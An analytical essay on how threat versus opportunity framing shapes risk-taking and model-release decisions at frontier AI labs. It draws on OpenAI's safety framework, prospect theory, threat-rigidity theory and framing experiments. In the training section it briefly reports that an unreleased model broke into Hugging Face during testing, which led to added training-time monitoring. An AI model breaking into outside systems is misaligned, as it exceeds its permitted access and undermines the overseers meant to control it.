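# Threat framing, opportunity framing and risk-taking at frontier AI labs

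## What the two frames are, and how an AI lab decides to take a risk

In the study of organizations, framing is the choice of how to describe a situation when the facts allow more than one description. A manager who learns that a new technology is about to reach the market can tell the staff that it threatens the company or that it gives the company an opportunity. Since 1981, researchers have asked whether this choice changes what people do, especially how much risk they take. The question now also arises at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders regularly decide whether to release a system whose effects they can't fully predict, and they talk about those decisions in terms of both danger and promise.

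### Threat and opportunity

The usual definitions come from the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson, who in 1987 gave each frame three features. A threat is a "negative situation in which loss is likely" and over which people have relatively little control, as quoted in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006). An opportunity is a positive situation in which gain is likely and people have a fair amount of control. *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of the literature, ranks this as the most widely used scheme for sorting the issues executives deal with.

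Threat and opportunity frames both convey urgency. George and colleagues point out that threats and opportunities both imply difficulty and tend to provoke some kind of action. A leader who wanted staff to treat a decision as routine would therefore use neither frame.

Jackson and Dutton (1988), in *Discerning threats and opportunities*, checked the definitions against how managers think. Their first study identified the characteristics that managers associate with each word. Their second, an experiment, showed that an issue's characteristics lead people to perceive it as a threat or as an opportunity. A message that emphasizes loss and helplessness can therefore work as a threat frame even without the word "threat".

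According to George and colleagues, when researchers later measured managers' interpretations, "negative or positive" didn't show up as a separate dimension, but the other two features, loss or gain and control, did. Those two correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56, so they shared roughly a quarter to a third of their variation. A manager can therefore expect a loss and still feel in charge, or feel helpless without expecting a loss. This matters because the two leading theories focus on different features. Prospect theory predicts bolder choices when people face losses, while the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts a retreat to familiar routines when they lose control.

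An invented case makes the features easier to see. A lab has finished a model, Model K. It performs well, but one test of whether it could help someone break into computer networks gave an unclear result, and settling the matter would take eight more weeks. A rival will probably release something similar in six. The chief executive could write this to the staff:

> We are in a bad position with Model K (*negative*). A rival will probably release something similar in six weeks, and customers who leave us for it may never come back (*loss*). We have one unclear cyber result that will take eight weeks to resolve, and we can't slow the rival down or get the answer sooner (*low control*).

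Or this:

> We are in a good position with Model K (*positive*). A rival will probably release something similar in six weeks, and many customers are still choosing, so we can win a lot of business (*gain*). One cyber result is unclear and needs eight weeks to settle, and we control both the test plan and the release date (*high control*).

Neither memo misstates the facts or recommends a date. A reader of the first might want to ship in week five, or might freeze. A reader of the second might conclude that there is time to finish the test, or that little can go wrong. *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, by Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner, describes one way the label could affect the decision: it may change how much information executives work through and how many of them take part.

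### Which threat?

The first memo is about a rival. The same chief executive could have written a threat memo about the model itself:

> Model K could do serious damage (*negative*). If the unclear cyber result is as bad as it might be, criminals will use the model to shut down hospitals (*loss*), and we can't undo that (*low control*).

This memo has all three features too, but it is an argument for waiting. A competitive threat is the danger that a rival gets ahead, takes the market or reaches a capability first, while a safety threat is the danger that the lab's own system causes serious harm. "We face a threat" can therefore be a reason to release sooner or to hold back. Counting threat-related words in executives' speeches without separating the two kinds of threat will group executives who want to hurry with those who want to stop.

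Some arguments combine safety and competitive threats. "If we don't release this, a less careful company will" describes a competitive threat, that a rival will release first, and gives safety as the reason to worry about it. The speaker may mean it as a safety argument, but it usually supports release, as the commercial argument does.

Opportunity is ambiguous too. A lab could see eight weeks of extra testing as an opportunity if it is seeking a safer model rather than more customers.

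### From training to release at one lab

A frontier AI lab develops the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs typically publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that particular capabilities or risks require before the lab trains a model further, uses it or releases it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) contains an early official version of the idea, in which labs set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are prepared to pause if the mitigations aren't in place. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. It also found substantial differences between the policies, so the steps at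 one lab are only an example.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its steps in some detail, mainly in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite of the document in August 2026, but no replacement seems to have come out by early December. A companion text, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), covers legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI published it in May 2026 and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. Suppose, then, that Model K belonged to OpenAI.

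**Training.** Engineers train a model on large amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Labs make some risk decisions at this stage. Constantin reported that since August 2026 OpenAI has required automated monitoring of reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI was not monitoring it this way because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said OpenAI was still building towards the most rigorous form of such documentation.

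**Safety tests.** Under the framework, OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems with no human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical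 in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It runs automated tests first, with indicative scores set in advance, and may follow them with slower "deep dives" involving outside experts or laboratory studies. It also tests alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior.

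It isn't entirely clear who now runs the capability tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Four outside organizations, including METR, also began assessments from inside the company in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

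**The advisory group.** Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders. Model K's unclear cyber result would go to this group. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive, and it may use its overall judgment as well as the scores. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

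If Model K counts as High, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to make any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

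The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it does so. The rationale is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. That may well be right in a given case, but the rule also means that a competitor's conduct can change how much protection OpenAI requires against its own model.

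**Executives and the board.** The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts any remaining risk and makes the final "go/no-go" decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The board's Safety and Security Committee, whose formation OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees major releases, according to OpenAI (2025). The committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse.

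OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the lab's own staff) and external deployment. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use, and further safeguards against malicious users before public release. OpenAI may approve either kind of deployment if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, but it must then write down why the risk is acceptable and what could foreseeably make that justification fail.

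"Acceptable" risk has no numerical definition. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found no AI developer that explicitly sets a limit on the risk it will tolerate comparable to the one in aviation, where the US regulator requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. OpenAI's 2026 document specifies a severity (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident) but no maximum probability. So the people deciding whether the safeguards on Model K "sufficiently minimize" the risk have to use their judgment, and they will have read one of the memos. If framing affects risk-taking at a lab, this decision is a likely place for it to happen.

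### Escalation, influence and deployment

Framing could affect three outcomes along this path.

Risk escalation means passing a safety concern up to people who can act on it, not that the risk itself increases. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, told the advisory group and the board committee in an open letter that their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, autumn 2026).

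Safety team influence is how much safety staff can change, delay or stop a decision, together with the resources they have to do it. Formal rules are only a rough guide to this influence, because an advisory group whose advice the chief executive always takes has more of it than a group with a veto it never dares to use.

A deployment decision is a decision to release a model to the public or use it inside the lab. These decisions are the hardest of the three to interpret, although public releases are the easiest to observe from outside. A warning can reach the chief executive without affecting the decision. Safety staff can win two more weeks of testing, after which the lab releases the model unchanged. A lab can also hold a model back because it is short of computing power.

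No known study measures how leaders inside an AI lab frame a situation and ties that to what the lab then releases, so an answer has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Theory gives reasons to expect an effect, though the main theories differ on its direction. In experiments, researchers give people the same facts in different words, much like the two memos about Model K. This is the cleanest way to show that the wording made the difference, but the participants rarely have much to lose. Managers of real firms do, but firms whose managers talk about threats are often in trouble, and it is hard to separate the effect of the talk from that of the trouble. Disaster investigators can read internal messages and question witnesses, so they can sometimes trace how a leader's priorities led an engineer to keep quiet, but they rarely study organizations that took the same risks without a disaster.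 Public statements, release records and insiders' accounts leave out most of what leaders say in private, although they are about the AI labs themselves. Findings from other industries apply to the labs only by analogy.

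## Why the theories disagree about which frame leads to more risk

Prospect theory predicts that people under threat make bolder choices, whereas threat-rigidity theory predicts that they retreat to routine, which researchers usually take to mean less risk. Both theories could be right despite the apparent contradiction, because they concern different kinds of threat and, to some extent, different meanings of "risk".

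### Threat-rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organizations all respond to a threat by taking in less information and concentrating control in fewer, more senior people. A familiar response then becomes more likely, because few people are looking for an alternative or are in a position to propose one. In this theory, a threat is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explained in their study of a downsizing company.

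A person under threat concentrates on the most prominent signals, neglects peripheral ones, and relies on prior beliefs instead of working through new information. According to unsigned study notes on the article, *threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), such people may also miss warnings or fail to follow directions. In the Model K case, an engineer who has heard about the rival's launch for weeks might think a lot about the launch date and very little about the odd cyber result.

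In a group, the effect depends on where members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to beat it. If it comes from outside and looks beatable, the group becomes more cohesive. Members support the leader, press one another to agree, ignore unusual solutions and discount dissent. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, the hypothesis predicts that cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens, dissent appears and control loosens. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the article, says people usually forget this second prediction. It matters for AI labs because a rival is an outside threat, but a dangerous model is something the lab built itself.

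Staw and colleagues used the same reasoning to question the psychologist Irving Janis's account of groupthink, in which close-knit groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Janis's cases all involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the group's closeness, may have led to the bad decisions.

At the organizational level, messages overload the usual channels, and managers rely on prior knowledge and communicate more simply. Authority moves to the top and procedures become more formal. The organization also cuts costs to conserve resources.

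Staw and colleagues built the hypothesis entirely from earlier work. For individuals, they drew on stress experiments, largely from the 1940s and 1950s; for groups, on research on cohesion and conformity; and for organizations, on studies of crisis and retrenchment. "Threat" and "control" had overlapping but different meanings across these fields, and they admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Newer work hasn't settled how threat affects individuals. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, describes mixed findings on whether threat disrupts complex decisions, and suspects this is partly because experimenters often used threats unrelated to the decision.

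The 1981 article also didn't treat all rigidity as a mistake. Repeating what worked last time may be right when conditions change gradually, but when they change radically, the old response no longer fits and makes the threat worse. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) noted that the term had nevertheless become pejorative. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argued that organizations can reduce rigidity with practices from high-reliability organizations and from crew resource management, which trains aircrews to share information and question the captain.

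In the main recent assessment, *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) complained that although the theory is popular, researchers have not been faithful to its assumptions and core arguments and have done little to develop it. They asked for work on which threats produce rigid responses, what conditions limit the effect, and how it unfolds over time and across levels. The first gap makes the theory hard to apply to an AI lab, because if researchers haven't established which threats make people rigid, nobody can be confident that a rival's launch or an alarming test result is one of them.

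### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, started from simple choices between gambles. Its central claim is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and not by the total they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much people value gains and losses of different sizes. Their median estimates give this value function, where x is the distance from the reference point:

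- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before, so a gain of 100 is worth less than twice a gain of 50. The factor of 2.25 means that a loss counts for a bit more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

Suppose finishing the eight-week test on Model K would leave the lab in a business position worth 50 for certain, while releasing now would leave it at 100 or at 0, with an even chance of each. Both options average 50. If the lab measures outcomes from 0, the sure 50 has a value of 50^0.88, or 31.3. The gamble has half the value of 100, or 57.5 / 2 = 28.8, so the lab prefers to wait.

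Now suppose a rival is already at 100 and the lab measures outcomes from that point. The sure 50 becomes a loss of 50, with a value of −2.25 × 31.3, or −70.4. The gamble becomes an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, with a value of half of −2.25 × 57.5, or −64.7. The gamble looks less bad than the sure option, so the lab releases.

There is also a case in between, in which the lab treats a tested release as normal and counts from 50.

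| Reference point | Finish the test | Release now | Preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0, where the lab started | 31.3 | 28.8 | Finish the test |
| 50, a tested release | 0 | −19.5 | Finish the test |
| 100, the rival's position | −70.4 | −64.7 | Release now |

The exponent causes the switch in the last row. Losing 100 hurts less than twice as much as losing 50, so an even chance of losing 100 seems preferable to losing 50 for certain. Loss aversion can't cause the switch, because its multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options there and doesn't change which one is better. Loss aversion does matter in the middle row, where the gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, and it strongly favors waiting. On these numbers, a leader who wanted caution would do better to make a tested release feel like the baseline than to talk about what the lab could gain.

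In the example, changing the reference point moves the decision modestly. A lab that counts from 0 would release once the chance of success passed about 54%, and a lab that counts from 100 would release at about 46%. But the example takes probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman found that their subjects gave moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which enlarges the shift. They estimated that a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of $200, and a sure loss of $100 is as unpleasant as a 64% chance of losing $200. By these estimates, the chance of success that would justify releasing Model K early falls from 71% to 36% when the lab starts to count from the rival's position.

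Small probabilities reverse the pattern, because people give them too much weight. The median subject treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, although the average loss is only $5. The same subject treated a 95% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $84, although the average loss is $95. So people tend to buy insurance against unlikely losses and gamble to avoid likely ones. For gains they tend to do the opposite, gambling on unlikely gains and preferring a sure amount to a likely gain. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed all four tendencies.

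This matters for safety threats, which often concern an unlikely disaster. Suppose the eight weeks of testing would mean a certain loss of 5 for the lab, while skipping them would bring a 5% chance of losing 100. If the 5% chance is weighted at exactly 5%, prospect theory favors skipping the test (−6.5 against −9.3). But the 1992 estimates give a 5% chance of loss a weight of about 11%, which lowers the value of skipping to −14.4, so the lab finishes the test. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people facing losses can also avoid risk when the larger loss is unlikely.

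Tversky and Kahneman limit the prediction about small probabilities to outcomes that aren't extreme. They also warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. A remote chance of catastrophe could dominate a lab's discussion or never come up, and prospect theory doesn't predict which.

The numbers come from graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who considered sums of up to $400 and received a flat $25 for taking part. The exponent may be different for chief executives. A more serious limitation is that the theory doesn't specify which reference point people will adopt. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that "no formal theory of framing is available". Someone who chooses the reference point afterwards can therefore use the theory to explain either decision about Model K.

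### Targets and survival

Executives don't seem to think about risk in quite this way. James March and Zur Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), concluded that managers are rather insensitive to probability estimates but are affected by whether their attention is on a critical performance target. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they regard as part of the job.

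March and Shapira suggested that managers switch between two reference points. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) describes these as the target and the survival point, where performance is so poor that the organization fails. Managers who have missed a target and focus on it see a gap they can close, so they take more risk as performance falls. Managers in the same position who focus on the survival point see themselves getting closer to failure, so they take less. The first group behaves as prospect theory predicts, while the second behaves much more as the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts.

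Audia and Greve added a rule to predict whether poor performance leads to more or less risk-taking. Managers focus on either their performance target or the point at which the firm would fail, whichever is closer, and a large stock of resources keeps a firm far from failure. They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using factory expansion as the risky decision. When returns fell below the firm's own past level, small firms expanded less. Large firms either expanded more or didn't change, depending on the measure of returns.

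One of their results complicates the Model K example. Returns below the average of other shipbuilders had no significant effect, so these managers seem to have compared their firm with its own past rather than with its rivals. Audia and Greve suggest that shipbuilders see themselves as unlike one another, and note that an earlier study of radio stations, which are more alike, did find strong effects of comparison with rivals. AI labs may, at a guess, be closer to the radio stations, because they sell similar products and report scores on many of the same benchmarks.

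The survival point also needs care when applied to a lab, because a lab protecting itself from bankruptcy may expose the public to more danger. For a shipbuilder, caution meant not spending money on a factory. A lab that is short of money might cautiously cancel an expensive training run and, for the same reason, rush out a finished model to bring in revenue. A well-funded lab can more easily afford eight weeks of testing, but if Audia and Greve are right, it is also more likely to focus on a missed target and take risks to reach it.

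### Resources and control

George and colleagues reconcile the theories differently, proposing that prospect theory applies when people expect to gain or lose resources, and threat-rigidity when they expect to gain or lose control. The original prospect theory experiments were about amounts of money or numbers of lives, with the odds stated. The studies behind threat-rigidity were about chaotic situations in which people didn't know what their actions would lead to.

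The managers March and Shapira interviewed fit this division fairly well. They thought risks were easier to justify after missing a target, as prospect theory would suggest. But they also thought risks were more justified when they had enough assets to feel in control of the organization's future, and they saw risks taken without that control as gambles.

George and colleagues derive four predictions. They are writing about legitimacy, meaning whether outsiders accept an organization's way of doing things as proper, so they treat doing what similar organizations do as safe and departing from it as risky.

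| What is at stake | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Depart from common practice (riskier). The University of Wisconsin System changed how it argued for its budget when state funding fell. | Follow common practice (safer). American cities copied the civil service rules of more established cities. |
| Control | Follow common practice (safer). Activist groups adopted the structures that their many constituents expected. | Depart from common practice (riskier). New professional associations in finance claimed a say over their field. |

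The examples illustrate the predictions but don't test them, because George and colleagues took the examples from existing studies and decided afterwards whether resources or control had been at stake. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber had already tested the two dimensions separately in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001). They found that threats had the effects the literature predicted but opportunities didn't, so the right-hand column has weaker support than the left. George and colleagues also say that the rows differ less when loss and uncertainty are extremely high, because prospect theory's predictions then come closer to those of threat-rigidity.

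The table is also hard to apply to AI. Staw and colleagues wrote about an organization's own routines, and George and colleagues wrote about what other organizations do. Neither is the same as the chance that a model hurts someone. If every lab releases models quickly, then releasing quickly is the safe choice in the table. A lab that paused for eight more weeks of testing would risk its standing and its customers, even though it made the public safer.

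### What a lab would do

Suppose the chief executive sends the staff one of three messages about Model K. The table shows the theories' most direct predictions, which nobody has tested in an AI lab. The last two columns differ only in what the lab is used to doing.

| Message | Prospect theory | Threat-rigidity, if the lab usually ships fast | Threat-rigidity, if the lab usually tests at length |
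|---|---|---|---|
| "We are falling behind" | Release early | Release early | Finish the test |
| "Our model may be dangerous" | Finish the test, if harm seems unlikely but possible | Release as usual | Run the usual tests |
| "This is ours to win" | Finish the test, unless people already count the win as theirs | No direct prediction; by extension, break the habit | No direct prediction; by extension, break the habit |

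The message **"We are falling behind"** invites people to measure outcomes from the rival's position, as in the last row of the worked example, so prospect theory predicts an early release. Threat-rigidity predicts that the lab will do whatever it normally does. If it normally ships fast, both theories predict an early release, but they disagree about how people would prepare for it. Prospect theory suggests they would gamble to catch up and look for new options, such as dropping a test they have always run, while threat-rigidity suggests they would follow the usual launch process and might hardly notice that the cyber result was unusual. If the lab normally tests at length, the theories predict opposite decisions.

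A real lab will have both habits, because its product staff are used to shipping and its safety staff are used to testing. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that control moves upward under threat, which favors the habits of senior leaders. This could happen at OpenAI without any rule change, because leadership can already decide without the Safety Advisory Group. If the chief executive is the most cautious person at the lab, centralization could even make the lab safer.

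The message could also make a warning less likely to get through. Staw and colleagues expect a group to unite and play down dissent when it faces an external threat it believes it can beat. A rival is an external threat, and staff at a leading lab probably believe they can beat it. If the organization also starts to cut costs, an eight-week test would be an obvious thing to cut.

In George and colleagues' theory, a lab's response depends on what its staff think they are losing. If it's customers, the theory predicts that the lab will try something its competitors aren't doing. If it's any say over where the technology is going, the theory predicts that the lab will copy its competitors, which means rushing if they are all rushing.

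**"Our model may be dangerous."** If people see a small but real chance of disaster, prospect theory predicts that they will accept the test, much as people buy insurance. They may not if the chance seems small enough to ignore. They may also gamble if they think disaster is likely whatever they do. Someone who expects a reckless competitor to release a similar model anyway could see an early release as the only remaining chance to avoid a large loss, so a warning about safety could lead them to hurry.

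Threat-rigidity theory's prediction depends heavily on whom the staff blame. If they think the lab itself has made a mistake, the forgotten half of the theory's prediction about groups applies, so dissent appears and leaders lose some control. That might help an engineer with a warning to be heard. If the chief executive instead talks about criminals who want to misuse the model, the staff again face an outside enemy and may unite behind their leaders.

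Even a lab with careful habits could make this mistake, because its staff would run the tests they know, and those might be the wrong tests for a new kind of capability. Staw and colleagues thought rigidity did harm in this situation, when people repeat a response that once worked after conditions have changed radically. The lab would take longer and look more cautious, but it might not reduce the danger much.

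When a chief executive tells staff "this is ours to win", prospect theory predicts caution, because people who will probably win something prefer not to put it at risk. But the word "ours" may lead staff to think of the market as already theirs. Their reference point then moves from winning nothing to winning everything, and anything less counts as a loss. The chief executive meant to describe an opportunity, but staff would weigh risks as if they had been told "we are falling behind". The prediction of caution also changes if the prize is enormous and unlikely, because people tend to gamble on long shots.

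Threat-rigidity theory has no explicit account of opportunity. George and colleagues, among others, infer that people who feel in control will go beyond their usual routines and take more risk. But going beyond a routine doesn't always increase risk. It could mean stopping to finish testing at a lab that usually ships fast, or making an unusually bold release at one that usually tests at length.

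People can also feel in control when they are not. George and colleagues cite research in which people bet more readily under an illusion of control, and organizations made over-optimistic forecasts after spending heavily on resources they only assumed would improve their capabilities. A lab that has spent a lot on safeguards could similarly overestimate how well they work.

These predictions all concern losses that the decision-makers themselves care about. If Model K helped criminals shut down a hospital, most of the harm would fall on patients. A chief executive thinking only about the company might count the resulting lawsuits and bad publicity but not the harm to patients, and so see only a small risk in a cyber result that everyone else would consider a large one.

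In practice, leaders are likely to send more than one of these messages in the same month. George and colleagues predict that decision-makers who can't tell whether resources or control are at stake will take two actions at once, a mainly substantive one to satisfy the more powerful party and a mainly symbolic one to satisfy the other. They cite firms that formally adopted stock buyback programs their boards wanted but whose chief executives didn't carry them out. Suppose a lab's investors could take away its money and a weaker regulator could take away some of its freedom to act. The prediction would be a bold release to satisfy the investors and a safety policy much like every other lab's to satisfy the regulator. If the regulator were stronger, the lab would follow common practice in substance and be bold mainly in its announcements.

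## Experiments that describe the same choice as a threat or an opportunity

Psychologists can test some of these predictions with a questionnaire. They describe the same decision in two ways, randomly assign each participant to read one version, and count how many people in each group choose the risky option. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the wording probably explains any difference in their choices that is larger than chance would produce.

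### The disease problem

The most famous experiment of this kind appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read the same outcomes described as deaths.

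| Version | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two rows describe identical programs. Prospect theory's value function predicts the switch. Someone who compares the outcomes with 600 deaths sees both programs as gains and takes the certain one, while someone who compares them with zero deaths sees both as losses and takes the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

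One objection is that the two versions may not mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" could mean "at least 400". If people read them that way, the certain program really is better in the first version, and it isn't a mistake to choose differently in the two versions. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this kind of ambiguity explains the effect. Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with precise wording in *Exactly* and still found the effect.

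Framing can also leave people worse off by their own standards. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two less popular options combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better, but only 3% picked both. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined odds, all of them chose the better pair. A lab that decides on each release separately could make the same mistake by avoiding risk where it is ahead and taking risks where it is behind.

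Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tried to replicate 13 psychological effects, including this one, in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease and replaced the United States with each participant's own country. The framing effect replicated but was smaller than in 1981, perhaps half as large or a little more, which would mean a gap of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points instead of 50. Across the 13 effects, it made little difference whether participants were in a laboratory or online, or in the United States or elsewhere.

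The COVID-19 pandemic made the invented disease much more realistic. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020 and found a larger framing effect than in ordinary times. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running pandemic policy for their own state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. But here the gap between the versions shrank to about 5 points, which could easily have been chance.

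Framing may still affect decisions that feel real. Among the 134 of Gaines's respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, although the group was too small for this to be statistically significant. Gaines also accidentally repeated the number 600 in the lives-saved version, which made it easier to see that the options were equivalent. He collected 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as Klein and colleagues', though none matched the original. The effect is therefore real but usually smaller than the textbook version, and its size is hard to predict for a particular decision.

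### A loss is not the same thing as a threat

Both versions of the disease problem describe a threat, a coming disease that will probably kill hundreds of people and that nobody can stop altogether. Tversky and Kahneman changed only how they counted the results of each program. A threat or opportunity frame instead describes the situation itself, including how much control people have over it, and can leave the options unchanged.

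In the Model K case, suppose that finishing the eight-week test would leave the lab with 50 of the 100 customers who are still choosing. The chief executive could write that testing "wins us 50 customers" or that it "loses us 50 customers", which is the same change of wording as in the disease problem. Separately, the chief executive could call the whole situation a threat or an opportunity. All four combinations make sense, including "This is a great opportunity, but we lose 50 customers if we finish the test."

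Highhouse and Yüce (1996), in *Perspectives, Perceptions, and Risk-Taking Behavior*, separated the two manipulations. Their first experiment, with 244 participants, examined how people perceive the risky option rather than their situation. These perceptions can be opposite. A person facing a certain loss may see a gamble as an opportunity to escape it, and a person with a certain gain may see the same gamble as a threat to what they have.

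In their second experiment, with 84 participants, opportunity wording led to more risk-taking than threat wording, and the loss problem led to more than the gain problem. These results fit prospect theory's prediction about losses and the usual reading of the threat-rigidity hypothesis about threats. Together they make the effect of a real memo hard to predict, because losses and threats normally occur together. "A rival is taking our customers and we can't stop it" contains a loss, which would encourage a gamble, and a threat, which would discourage one. The sample was also small for an experiment with two manipulations, so the relative strength of the two effects is unknown.

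*Risk Perception and Risky Choice* (Xie and Wang, 2003) reports a similar test with 142 students in Beijing. The students read a business scenario and chose whether to take a risk. Each version placed the business in either a loss or a gain situation and presented the decision as either an opportunity or a threat. The table shows how many students took the risk, calculated from the published percentages and the total of 142.

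| Situation | Opportunity frame | Threat frame |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss | 59.5% (22 of 37) | 30.6% (11 of 36) |
| Gain | 69.4% (25 of 36) | 69.7% (23 of 33) |

The opportunity frame almost doubled the share of students who took the risk when the business was losing, but made no difference when it was gaining. Across both situations, 64% took the risk under the opportunity frame and 49% under the threat frame, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a simple test of these counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time, above the usual cutoff of 5%.

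The 29-point gap in the loss situation is unlikely to be chance, but the claim that framing matters *more* in a loss than in a gain needs its own test. On the same counts, the difference between the two gaps also falls slightly short of statistical significance, with a p-value of about 6%. The result is a decent reason to suspect that wording matters most when an organization is in trouble, but it doesn't establish it.

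The table also shows that about 70% of the students took the risk in the gain situation and only 45% in the loss situation, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts and of what Highhouse and Yüce found. Perhaps the students thought that a healthy business could afford a gamble, as March and Shapira's managers did when they had plenty of assets. So people don't reliably respond to a business scenario as they do to the disease problem, even when the scenario includes losses and gains.

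In the loss row, the group that heard a bad situation described as an opportunity took more risk than the group that heard it described as a threat. If that result did carry over to AI labs, a chief executive whose lab has fallen behind might encourage more recklessness by saying "this is our chance" than by saying "we are in danger". That would go against the common worry that a frightened lab will rush.

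### Innovation under threat

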